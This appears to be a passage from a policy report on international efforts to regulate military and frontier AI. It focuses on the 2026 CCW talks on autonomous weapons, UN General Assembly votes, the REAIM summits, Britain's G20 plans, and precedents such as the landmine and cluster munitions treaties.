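Britain did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called its absence noticeable. But Britain has its own plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 presidency" in 2027, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted the G20's leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027.

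10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these caps training or forbids a capability, so a single holdout would damage the compact less than it would damage a training limit. But if the United States refused to join, most of the leading developers would still be outside the compact.

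Britain's main offer is the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which Burnham has opened to other countries. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. But the institute can test models before release only if the companies cooperate. Ministers are considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, which would give Britain some leverage over those that operate there. Burnham has not threatened the superpowers, and doing so would be awkward for him. In the speech in which he presented Britain as an "honest broker", he announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

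The G20 has the right members for such a bargain, including the United States, China, Russia, India, France and Saudi Arabia. But it issues declarations by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. British officials seem to be preparing for a refusal. In enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, one person familiar with the discussions speaks of building something close to a "coalition of the willing". Some in government see two stages, first technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and then a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

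A coalition without those two could agree on standards and require them for access to its markets, as LaForge and Orr suggest, but it could not make a cap on training safe. The timetable is also slow. The G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 has no separate session on AI, and the meetings that shape the British agenda run into the following March. Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

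## The consensus rule in the autonomous weapons talks

The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons are the longest test so far of a formal veto over military AI. Governments have discussed the subject there since 2014, and any party could have blocked a decision at any step. They have agreed on principles, on the elements of a possible instrument and, in November 2026, on a mandate to write one, but none of these agreements is binding yet.

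### From informal meetings to an agreed text

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold every five years, then set up the formal expert group. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles. They affirm, among other things, that humans remain responsible for using these weapons and that international humanitarian law applies to them. This law governs conduct in war and requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. It already bound every party, so accepting the principles required governments to give up little.

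Many states wanted the next Review Conference, in December 2021, to start negotiations on a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those that resisted, and the conference only extended the group's work, with ten days of meetings in 2022. In 2023 the parties found wording that both camps could accept. The group would formulate "elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature, so one government could read "instrument" as a treaty and another as a declaration. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, calls this a "carefully crafted formula".

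The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the most detailed public account of the elements the group adopted in September 2026. Under these elements, as in the group's 2025 draft, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A weapon does not count if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment of the strike. A drone that searches an area for radars would therefore count, but one sent to destroy a particular bridge at dawn would not, even if it flew there by itself.

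Under the elements, armed forces should use these weapons within a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable the weapons. They should also guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

To reach consensus, the group left out the most contested limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, wrote in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on specific bans and had mostly restated general principles. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was dropped. At the start of the year, some participants had already complained that a draft lacked previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching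 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. France described the same text as having clear prohibitions. These accounts are compatible, because a text can have clear prohibitions that add nothing to the existing law of war.

### What each camp proposed

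In a working paper of 4 November, the United States called for a non-binding instrument, which states could apply at once, without ratification, and revise as the technology changed. It argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under its five-year plan, the expert group would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

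Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November by proposing to negotiate a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations instead of discussing them all again beforehand. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument.

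Russia had little interest in either plan. In its position paper for the parties' 2024 meeting, it supported further work only under a "discussion mandate" and by consensus, and considered existing law sufficient (Russian Federation, 2024). Its representative repeated in September 2026 that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

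### The Review Conference of 16–21 November 2026

The conference stopped before noon on its first day when Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Six hours later the Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was still looking for a way out of what he called a "procedural impasse", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying the German news agency DPA, reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session and that no other state supported the demand.

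According to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their November 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. The 2025 meeting followed a shortened format agreed in advance. It lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

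When the preparatory meeting opened in September 2026, Russia's representative accused observers of using earlier meetings for politicised attacks on states, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2026). He argued that the rules give observers no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. Russia accepted the rules for that meeting alone, on condition that observers made no accusations, and said that its consent set no precedent. A working paper that the United Nations (2025) published only in Russian proposes that, at a related conference, each observer speak once, informally, after states have discussed every substantive item.

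Observers cannot block a decision, so the dispute was not about their votes. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU para regular el uso* (2026) reports that Moscow complained of irresponsible behaviour by the European Union. The two explanations may be much the same if the statements Russia considers politicised are about its war.

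Thöni moved the talks behind closed doors, where the parties could discuss a mandate without having adopted an agenda. They spent much of the week there, and The News International reports that Russia's objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. On Thursday Russia asked for changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Friday it continued to raise "objections and minor amendments", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

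The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday, but delegates did not reach agreement until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which draws on reporting by the French news agency AFP, describes the night. Delegates had to move from the main hall to a crowded smaller room because technicians were preparing the hall for the opening of the world chess championship. Many stood for a long time around the Russian representative, and 15 later withdrew to a staircase to talk quietly.

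The seven states had asked for negotiations on a protocol with new prohibitions and restrictions. A draft seen by AFP still proposed negotiations, but on a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law and add further rules "where appropriate". The adopted text drops the word "negotiate" and no longer commits the parties to a protocol. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that Thöni said some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The newspaper gives the replacement as "develop", whereas Løvold and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, use "elaborate". This is probably a difference in translation, since the French *élaborer* can mean either.

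### What the mandate requires and leaves open

According to 日本時事新聞, which draws on the adopted version of the final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11), the expert group's mandate is to produce an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. In preparing it, the group must consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states comply, and whether states need to codify the law or develop it further.

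The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will report progress to the parties that November. In 2028 the group must give the parties a final report with a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

News reports of this result conflict. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) states that the parties agreed to open formal negotiations, while others report only that discussions will continue. The mandate falls between the two. The 2023 mandate called only for elements of an instrument, and the new one calls for the instrument itself, but the parties did not describe the work as a negotiation or agree that the result should bind them. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear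 and immediate negotiation mandate". According to A News, Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

The verb in the mandate may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, began with a Russian-sponsored mandate to "elaborate" a convention. But that mandate specified a treaty from the start, whereas the parties in Geneva left the choice between a treaty and a declaration to a group in which every state can object.

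The table compares the adopted mandate with the proposals. The last column multiplies the yearly meeting days by the number of years before the group must deliver its text.

| Proposal | What the group would write | When | Formal meetings | Days until the text is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year | 30 |
| Seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 | 25 |
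| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided nature | 2028 | 10 days a year | 20 |

The compromise combines a deadline close to what treaty supporters wanted with the American number of days per year, so the group has less formal meeting time than any of the proposals would have given it. It needed 30 days to agree on the elements and now has 20 to turn them into an instrument and settle the legal question it had avoided. Informal consultations can make up some of the difference. The US delegation itself had said in September that the work would need more sessions.

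The United States accepted a final report three years earlier than it had proposed, and Russia accepted a group that writes an instrument instead of only discussing one. Neither country conceded much, because either can still object to the text, to a recommendation that it be binding, and to its adoption by the parties.

### Where the other states stood

Counts of the states in favour of a treaty vary because they measure different things. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. NPR counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating them. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly committee's resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, so a government could vote yes without committing itself to a treaty.

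Most of the positions in the next table come from statements at the September preparatory meeting, as transcribed by the United Nations. The transcript is automatic and not an official record.

| State | Position on the next step |
|---|---|
| Israel | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | Wanted time for structured deliberation, and no "stigmatization" of the technology |
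| Japan | Wanted rules that could command consensus |
| South Korea | Wanted the expert group to continue, with all major states taking part |
| United Kingdom | Wanted a new mandate with broad support; did not call for negotiations |
| France | Open to negotiations, but willing to accept another mandate for the sake of consensus |
| Switzerland | Wanted a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
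| South Africa | Wanted a clear negotiating mandate within the CCW |

NPR lists France among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while other reports describe it as promoting a compromise. Both accounts are probably right, since Head Topics reports that France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Germany, also on NPR's list, had submitted a joint working paper on the options with Belgium, France and Singapore. Of these four, only Belgium joined the seven-state proposal. France and Germany therefore seem to have wanted binding rules without insisting on the fastest route to them.

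Britain is easy to misclassify because it praised the expert group warmly and called for "meaningful progress", wording that would fit almost any mandate. At the September meeting, it neither asked for binding rules nor publicly ruled them out.

China abstained in October, while Russia and the United States voted no. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that Beijing maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. It can therefore support new rules and still keep most of the weapons its armed forces are likely to want.

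Ukraine does not fit neatly into either camp. It has an interest in restraining Russian weapons, but its own defence depends heavily on drones. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists it among the states that, like Russia, wanted to keep the disputed word "lethal" in the definition. This suggests Ukraine prefers a narrow instrument, but does not show whether it would accept a binding one.

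### What a reluctant state can do with the rule

A state that opposes new rules can usually block them by using up the time, without rejecting them openly. Every CCW conference has to confirm its rules of procedure and adopt an agenda, so each party can object before any discussion of weapons begins. The November conference did neither. It also failed to carry out its formal review of how the convention and its protocols are working. Nakamitsu regretted that failure, which came at a time of rising civilian casualties.

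Delay puts more pressure on the states that want a result. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the last day that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". A government content with no agreement can wait until the final night and then ask for concessions in return for not blocking one. Moving the talks behind closed doors also kept the ICRC and campaigners, who might have criticised an obstructive state in public, out of much of the bargaining.

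An objector can also weaken a text word by word. Supporters of a treaty lost the ban on unpredictable weapons in September, then the word "negotiate" and the commitment to a protocol in November. They probably preferred each loss to having no text. But after such a consensus, the next round starts from the weaker version, and the supporters must bargain to recover what they gave up. Switzerland tried to limit this effect in September by insisting that the omitted elements remain under consideration.

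Sheltering behind another state's objection is the hardest tactic to prove. An anonymous diplomat told AFP on the last night that the parties were very close to agreeing to negotiate something, and that only one delegation was actively opposing it. Meyer disagreed, saying that "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries stood behind Russia.

The evidence supports the diplomat on procedure, because no other state backed the Russian demand about observers and Russia made most of the reported objections on the last two days. It supports Meyer on binding rules. The United States had argued against such rules in writing two weeks earlier, and it voted against the October resolution with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main states blocking agreement during the week, and NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous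 weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that advocates blamed the United States as well as Russia.

The two remarks are also about slightly different things. A government can agree to negotiate and still refuse a binding result, so Russia may have been alone in resisting the word "negotiate" while several states resisted a treaty. If Russia had given way that night, the mandate might well have kept the word. But it would probably still have left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, because the United States had strong reason to object to committing to binding rules.

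Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" if others would already reject everything it would reject, which makes its own veto unnecessary. If Russia blocks every text the United States dislikes, the United States gets the same result without using its veto, and Russia takes most of the blame. China may benefit in the same way, since it has not had to say which binding rules it would accept.

Consensus makes such shelter easy because it leaves little record. The final document notes that the parties could not adopt their agenda or rules, but does not name the objectors or give their reasons. In a vote, each government has to choose in public. Israel's opposition is clear from the October vote, for example, but its part in the closed talks is known only from press reports.

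### The argument for keeping consensus

Many governments that want new rules still defend the consensus requirement, mainly because it keeps the states that own the weapons in the talks. South Korea said in September that the participation of all major states keeps the work practical and effective. India, which has large armed forces and tense relations with some of its neighbours, told the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against parallel sets of rules.

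日本時事新聞 points out that Japan's neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, as did its ally the United States, while China abstained. A protocol without these four states would restrict Japanese forces but leave the weapons around Japan untouched. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding provisions.

Some evidence also suggests that consensus can produce useful agreements. In 1995 the CCW parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, and it had 111 parties by May 2026. The September elements gave Russia, China and the United States a common description of an autonomous weapon for the first time, which the US delegation said had "long eluded us". If states later write a treaty outside the CCW, they can start from wording that all three have already accepted.

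Critics answer that including these states in the talks has not restrained them. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund said that the draft seemed designed to keep the talks in a "dysfunctional consensus process for years to come". Blinding lasers are also a weak precedent, because no major army depended on them in 1995, while several armies are now building autonomous functions into weapons they already use. The longer the talks last, the more these armies would have to give up under a ban.

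The critics can add that a state does not need the consensus rule to avoid obligations it dislikes, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could let one pass and refuse to join. The veto therefore protects sceptical states mainly from political pressure. A protocol adopted under UN auspices would make the weapons look illegitimate, and allies or customers that joined might refuse to buy them or fight alongside forces that use them. India's concern about stigma suggests that governments take these effects seriously.

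Some parties have looked for ways around an objection without leaving the convention. In September, Panama suggested exploring Article 8, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to consider an additional protocol. A majority could then hold talks despite an objection, but a single party could probably still block the resulting protocol, since protocols are also adopted by consensus. Panama also proposed cutting the expert group's meetings to five days a year if its new mandate resembled the old one, arguing that repeating the same discussions was not worth the cost.

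In the bargaining model, a veto loses much of its value when the other states can credibly take the agreement elsewhere. Several of those states have said they do not want to do so. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate and in the same statement cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention. Russia, which has an interest in keeping the talks where it holds a veto, called other forums "counterproductive". As long as treaty supporters say publicly that they will stay, Russia and the United States risk little by refusing a binding text in 2028.

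## What a majority can do without the great powers

A majority blocked in Geneva can pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly or outside the UN. Neither route binds states that don't join, so the value of going ahead depends largely on whether a treaty can still influence them.

### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The UN General Assembly and its First Committee have voted on autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and AI in nuclear command.

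| Date and body | Subject | Count | Against | Notable abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| November 2024, First Committee | Military AI | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
| December 2024, full Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Israel |
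| December 2025, full Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China, Iran, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| December 2025, full Assembly | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
| December 2025, full Assembly | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states in all |
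| October 2026, First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia |

The last vote, which Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* dates to 29 October, took place in committee, not in the General Assembly as that article and several others report. The full Assembly still has to confirm the result. UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* gave early December as the expected time for the Assembly to adopt the committee's nuclear disarmament text, and the Assembly normally takes the committee's texts together.

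Small changes in the number of votes in favour mean little, because they depend on which delegations are present. In 2025 the committee approved the autonomous weapons text with 156 votes, and a month later the Assembly adopted it with 164. Which states oppose or abstain is more informative. India voted no in 2023 but neither opposed the 2025 text nor abstained on it, perhaps because that text left the work in Geneva, as India wanted. China has abstained on autonomous weapons texts but not on those about military AI in general, for which it presumably voted yes.

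The United States changed its position the most. It voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and for the military AI resolution in 2024, then opposed the 2025 resolutions on both subjects. The new military AI text did little more than schedule three days of informal talks. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation objected because such talks might lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects the vote to President Trump's call for American dominance in AI. Bruun and colleagues also cite the change of administration, along with geopolitical tension and objections to the wording.

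The Biden administration had not wanted the Assembly to take over the subject either. When the United States voted yes in 2023, its representative said it did not support a parallel process that would weaken the Geneva group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The later change in the US position was therefore from accepting discussion at the UN to resisting it. In October 2026 the US delegation said the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

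Opposition was broader to the resolution on nuclear command, with six of the nine nuclear-armed states voting no (all except China, India and Pakistan). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the resolution demanded human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. This covers much more than the final decision to launch, and could be read to include software that sorts warning data.

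But scope cannot fully explain why the three Western states were opposed. Britain, France and the United States made their own broad pledge in 2022, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. They seem to have objected at least partly to other states telling them what to do with their nuclear forces. Russia did not join the pledge, so it is harder to tell from its vote whether it objected to the content or the forum.

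Support also weakens slightly when a text points towards obligations. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on parts of the autonomous weapons resolution. The paragraph that mentioned future negotiations passed the Assembly by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. Fewer states vote on single paragraphs than on whole texts, so the fair comparison is with the other paragraphs voted on separately, which received between 140 and 150 votes in favour.

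The great powers do not object to majority voting in principle. Russia and China use the Assembly to promote their own treaty on weapons in outer space, and a resolution on that subject passed in 2025 by 123 votes to 52. In October 2026 Russia also proposed a text favouring a binding treaty on cyberspace.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, produce voluntary texts. States should have found these easy to endorse if they objected only to binding rules.

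| Summit | Endorsed the text | Attended but declined |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including China and the United States | Israel |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 63 states, including the United States, Britain and France | China, India, Israel |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of about 85 states present, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine | China, United States |

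The two leading AI powers both accepted the first text and declined the third. The first was a general call for responsible use, while the Seoul text listed specific actions, so stronger content may explain part of the decline. Early totals are also unreliable because governments can endorse a text after a summit ends. But the United States' refusal in 2026 matches its vote in the Assembly two months earlier, and shows that it now objects even to documents with no legal force.

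China's conduct in 2024 suggests that the forum matters as much as the wording. China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which included a commitment to human control in nuclear decisions. Two months later in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted a narrower commitment on nuclear use in a joint statement with only the United States. A great power may agree with its main rival to restraints it would refuse at a conference of 60 states, because the rival offers the same restraint in return.

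The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. Its hosts could try to win back the United States and China with a weaker text, or keep the stronger text as a standard for the states that want it. Keeping the stronger text would give armed forces that already work together, such as those of NATO's European members, common rules for testing and approving AI, but it would do little to change Chinese or American practice.

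### How states have left consensus forums

States have escaped consensus rules in several ways.

In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty. They wrote the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. China, India, Pakistan and Russia also stayed out. In Ottawa 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in 1999, after 40 had ratified it.

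Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after a 2006 CCW conference failed to open negotiations on a ban. In February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty lets members fight alongside states that still use the weapons, a provision meant to keep the support of American allies.

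This process also made the United States more willing to accept some limits in Geneva. It had resisted a CCW negotiation on cluster munitions in 2006, but supported one once the Norwegian process was under way. By 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol that would have banned only older models. About 50 states used the consensus rule to block it because they thought it would legitimise weapons they had already banned.

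The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, was negotiated within the UN. The United States had made consensus a condition of its support for the talks, and on 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, much as others had done with the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with China, India and Russia among the 23 abstentions. China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

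For the nuclear ban, the Assembly itself called a conference in which no state had a veto. In July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands opposed and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty has been in force since 2021, and 95 states had signed it by late 2025.

The Arms Trade Treaty is the least helpful precedent for autonomous weapons, although its procedure is the easiest to copy. The three states that blocked it were minor arms exporters, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany voted for it. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the main objectors include two of the largest producers. A vote in New York would bypass their formal veto but not whatever de facto veto they have.

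Leaving a negotiating forum also does lasting political damage. In 2023 Cuba still complained that the Arms Trade Treaty had been adopted "prematurely, without consensus", and Egypt objected to the landmine treaty partly because it was negotiated outside the UN. A disputed procedure gives reluctant governments a respectable reason to refuse, though these two might have stayed out anyway. Cuba, for example, said that it wanted mines for defence against the United States.

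### Whether absent powers change their conduct

Supporters of these treaties argue that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so that even states that never joined find it embarrassing to use and hard to sell. The landmine treaty provides the best evidence. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 the Obama administration gave them up everywhere except Korea. India told the First Committee in 2023 that it observes a moratorium on exporting mines. Legal trade in them has almost disappeared, and recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

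This restraint was weakest where mines were most useful. The American exception covered the one border where Washington expected to need them. Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020. Joe Biden restored them in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, where Russia has laid them on a huge scale. By 2024, annual casualties worldwide had risen above 6,000 again.

Cluster munitions followed a similar course. Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production in 2016 after orders fell and foreign sales became politically difficult. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of cluster munitions from its stocks. The nuclear ban has had even less effect, since all nine nuclear-armed states continue to modernise their arsenals.

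It is also hard to tell whether armies used fewer mines because of stigma or because they needed them less. Rich armies had other ways to do what mines do, so some would have used fewer even without a treaty. Treaties had a clearer effect on states that joined despite having substantial stocks. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all gave up cluster munitions, although Russia and China kept theirs and the United States did not sign the ban. A majority treaty may therefore change the conduct of middle powers more than that of the main possessors.

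Even that effect depends on members feeling safe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine said it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

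Five departures have not destroyed a treaty with more than 160 members. But the states that left were the ones most likely to need mines, so the ban may prevent little of the mine-laying that would otherwise occur, even if the remaining members comply. The five left in response to the conduct of a state outside the treaty. This reverses the usual account of stigma, in which members influence the conduct of outsiders.

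The same governments have not turned against limits on autonomous weapons. Finland joined 41 other states in calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons in September 2025, two months after giving notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty. Of the five, only Poland abstained on that year's Assembly resolution, and none voted against it. However, calling for talks commits a state to little, so it is uncertain what these governments would sign.

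### From mines to drones and software

Campaigners against landmines could show the public both the mines, which remain in the ground, and their victims. Autonomy is harder to show because it is often a setting in a drone's software. If a drone destroys a vehicle, the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target, so a government accused of breaking the norm can plausibly deny it. Armies may have useful records but are unlikely to publish them.

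A ban on autonomous weapons would also be easier to reverse than a ban on mines. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and must now rebuild its supply. A state that gave up autonomous attack could keep the same drones, with an operator approving each strike, and restore the banned function by changing the software. That might make the treaty easier for governments to join. But members would trust one another less in a crisis, because each would know how quickly the others could switch.

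The largest difference from the landmine campaign is probably military usefulness. Electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can finish its attack alone still works, so Ukraine and Russia both have strong reasons to want such drones. Most of the states that joined the landmine ban gave up little of military value.

Stigma might work better for narrower rules. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. A ban on targeting people would resemble the ban on antipersonnel mines, which left anti-vehicle mines legal. Armies could keep many of the systems they value most, such as those that intercept missiles or attack radars. But a drone that can recognise a tank may need little new software to recognise a soldier.

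Acting early may also help a majority, because a norm formed now would not have to overcome decades of established practice. Activists cited in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in wide use. That may change, because these weapons are cheap to make and can spread quickly.

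Treaty members could use their purchases to put some pressure on outsiders. If several large European armies could buy only drones that keep a person in charge of each strike, American and Israeli manufacturers would have a reason to offer them, though they could still sell drones without that control to their own countries' armed forces.

These arguments apply poorly to limits on frontier AI. Training a model produces no wounded civilians for a campaign to point to, and companies do it out of public view. A treaty without the United States and China would also leave out nearly all the leading developers.

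### Who might leave Geneva

A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons would have enough initial support. In September 2026 more than 70 states backed the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The cluster munitions process began with 46 states. But the 42 states that made the original appeal in 2025 wanted negotiations "within the CCW", so the figure of 70 measures support for negotiations in general, and the number of states willing to negotiate outside the CCW is probably much smaller.

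The 42 states include France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, which have large arms industries, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine are not among them. A treaty limited to the 42 would restrain some important producers but leave out several countries with large drone programmes or dangerous neighbours.

Such a group could already prepare in the Assembly. Its 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, attended by 96 states. Bruun and colleagues report that many welcomed the chance to discuss police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups, which the CCW's focus on the law of war largely leaves out. Most still preferred Geneva for negotiations. The 2025 resolution scheduled no further meetings, apparently because governments were waiting for the expert group to finish.

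The November 2026 mandate could prolong that wait until 2028. Treaty supporters could shorten it by asking the Assembly in 2027 to approve a negotiating conference that would open only if the expert group failed in 2028. States that still hoped for a consensus text could vote for this without abandoning the Geneva talks. Russia might ignore the threat, as it has ignored the landmine treaty. The United States and India have more reason to take it seriously, because they would have no veto over the text and their allies and customers might sign it.

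## The Security Council and its veto

Unlike a majority in the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind states that object, and it can back its decisions with sanctions or force. Any of the five permanent members can veto those decisions. The Council has held four formal meetings on AI since 2023 and has not adopted any limits.

### What the Charter allows

Article 26 of the United Nations Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments", with help from the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, who are supposed to work through a Military Staff Committee. The Council would then submit the plan to the UN's members, who could accept or reject it, so a plan for autonomous weapons under this article would not oblige any state to follow it. The Council has never submitted such a plan.

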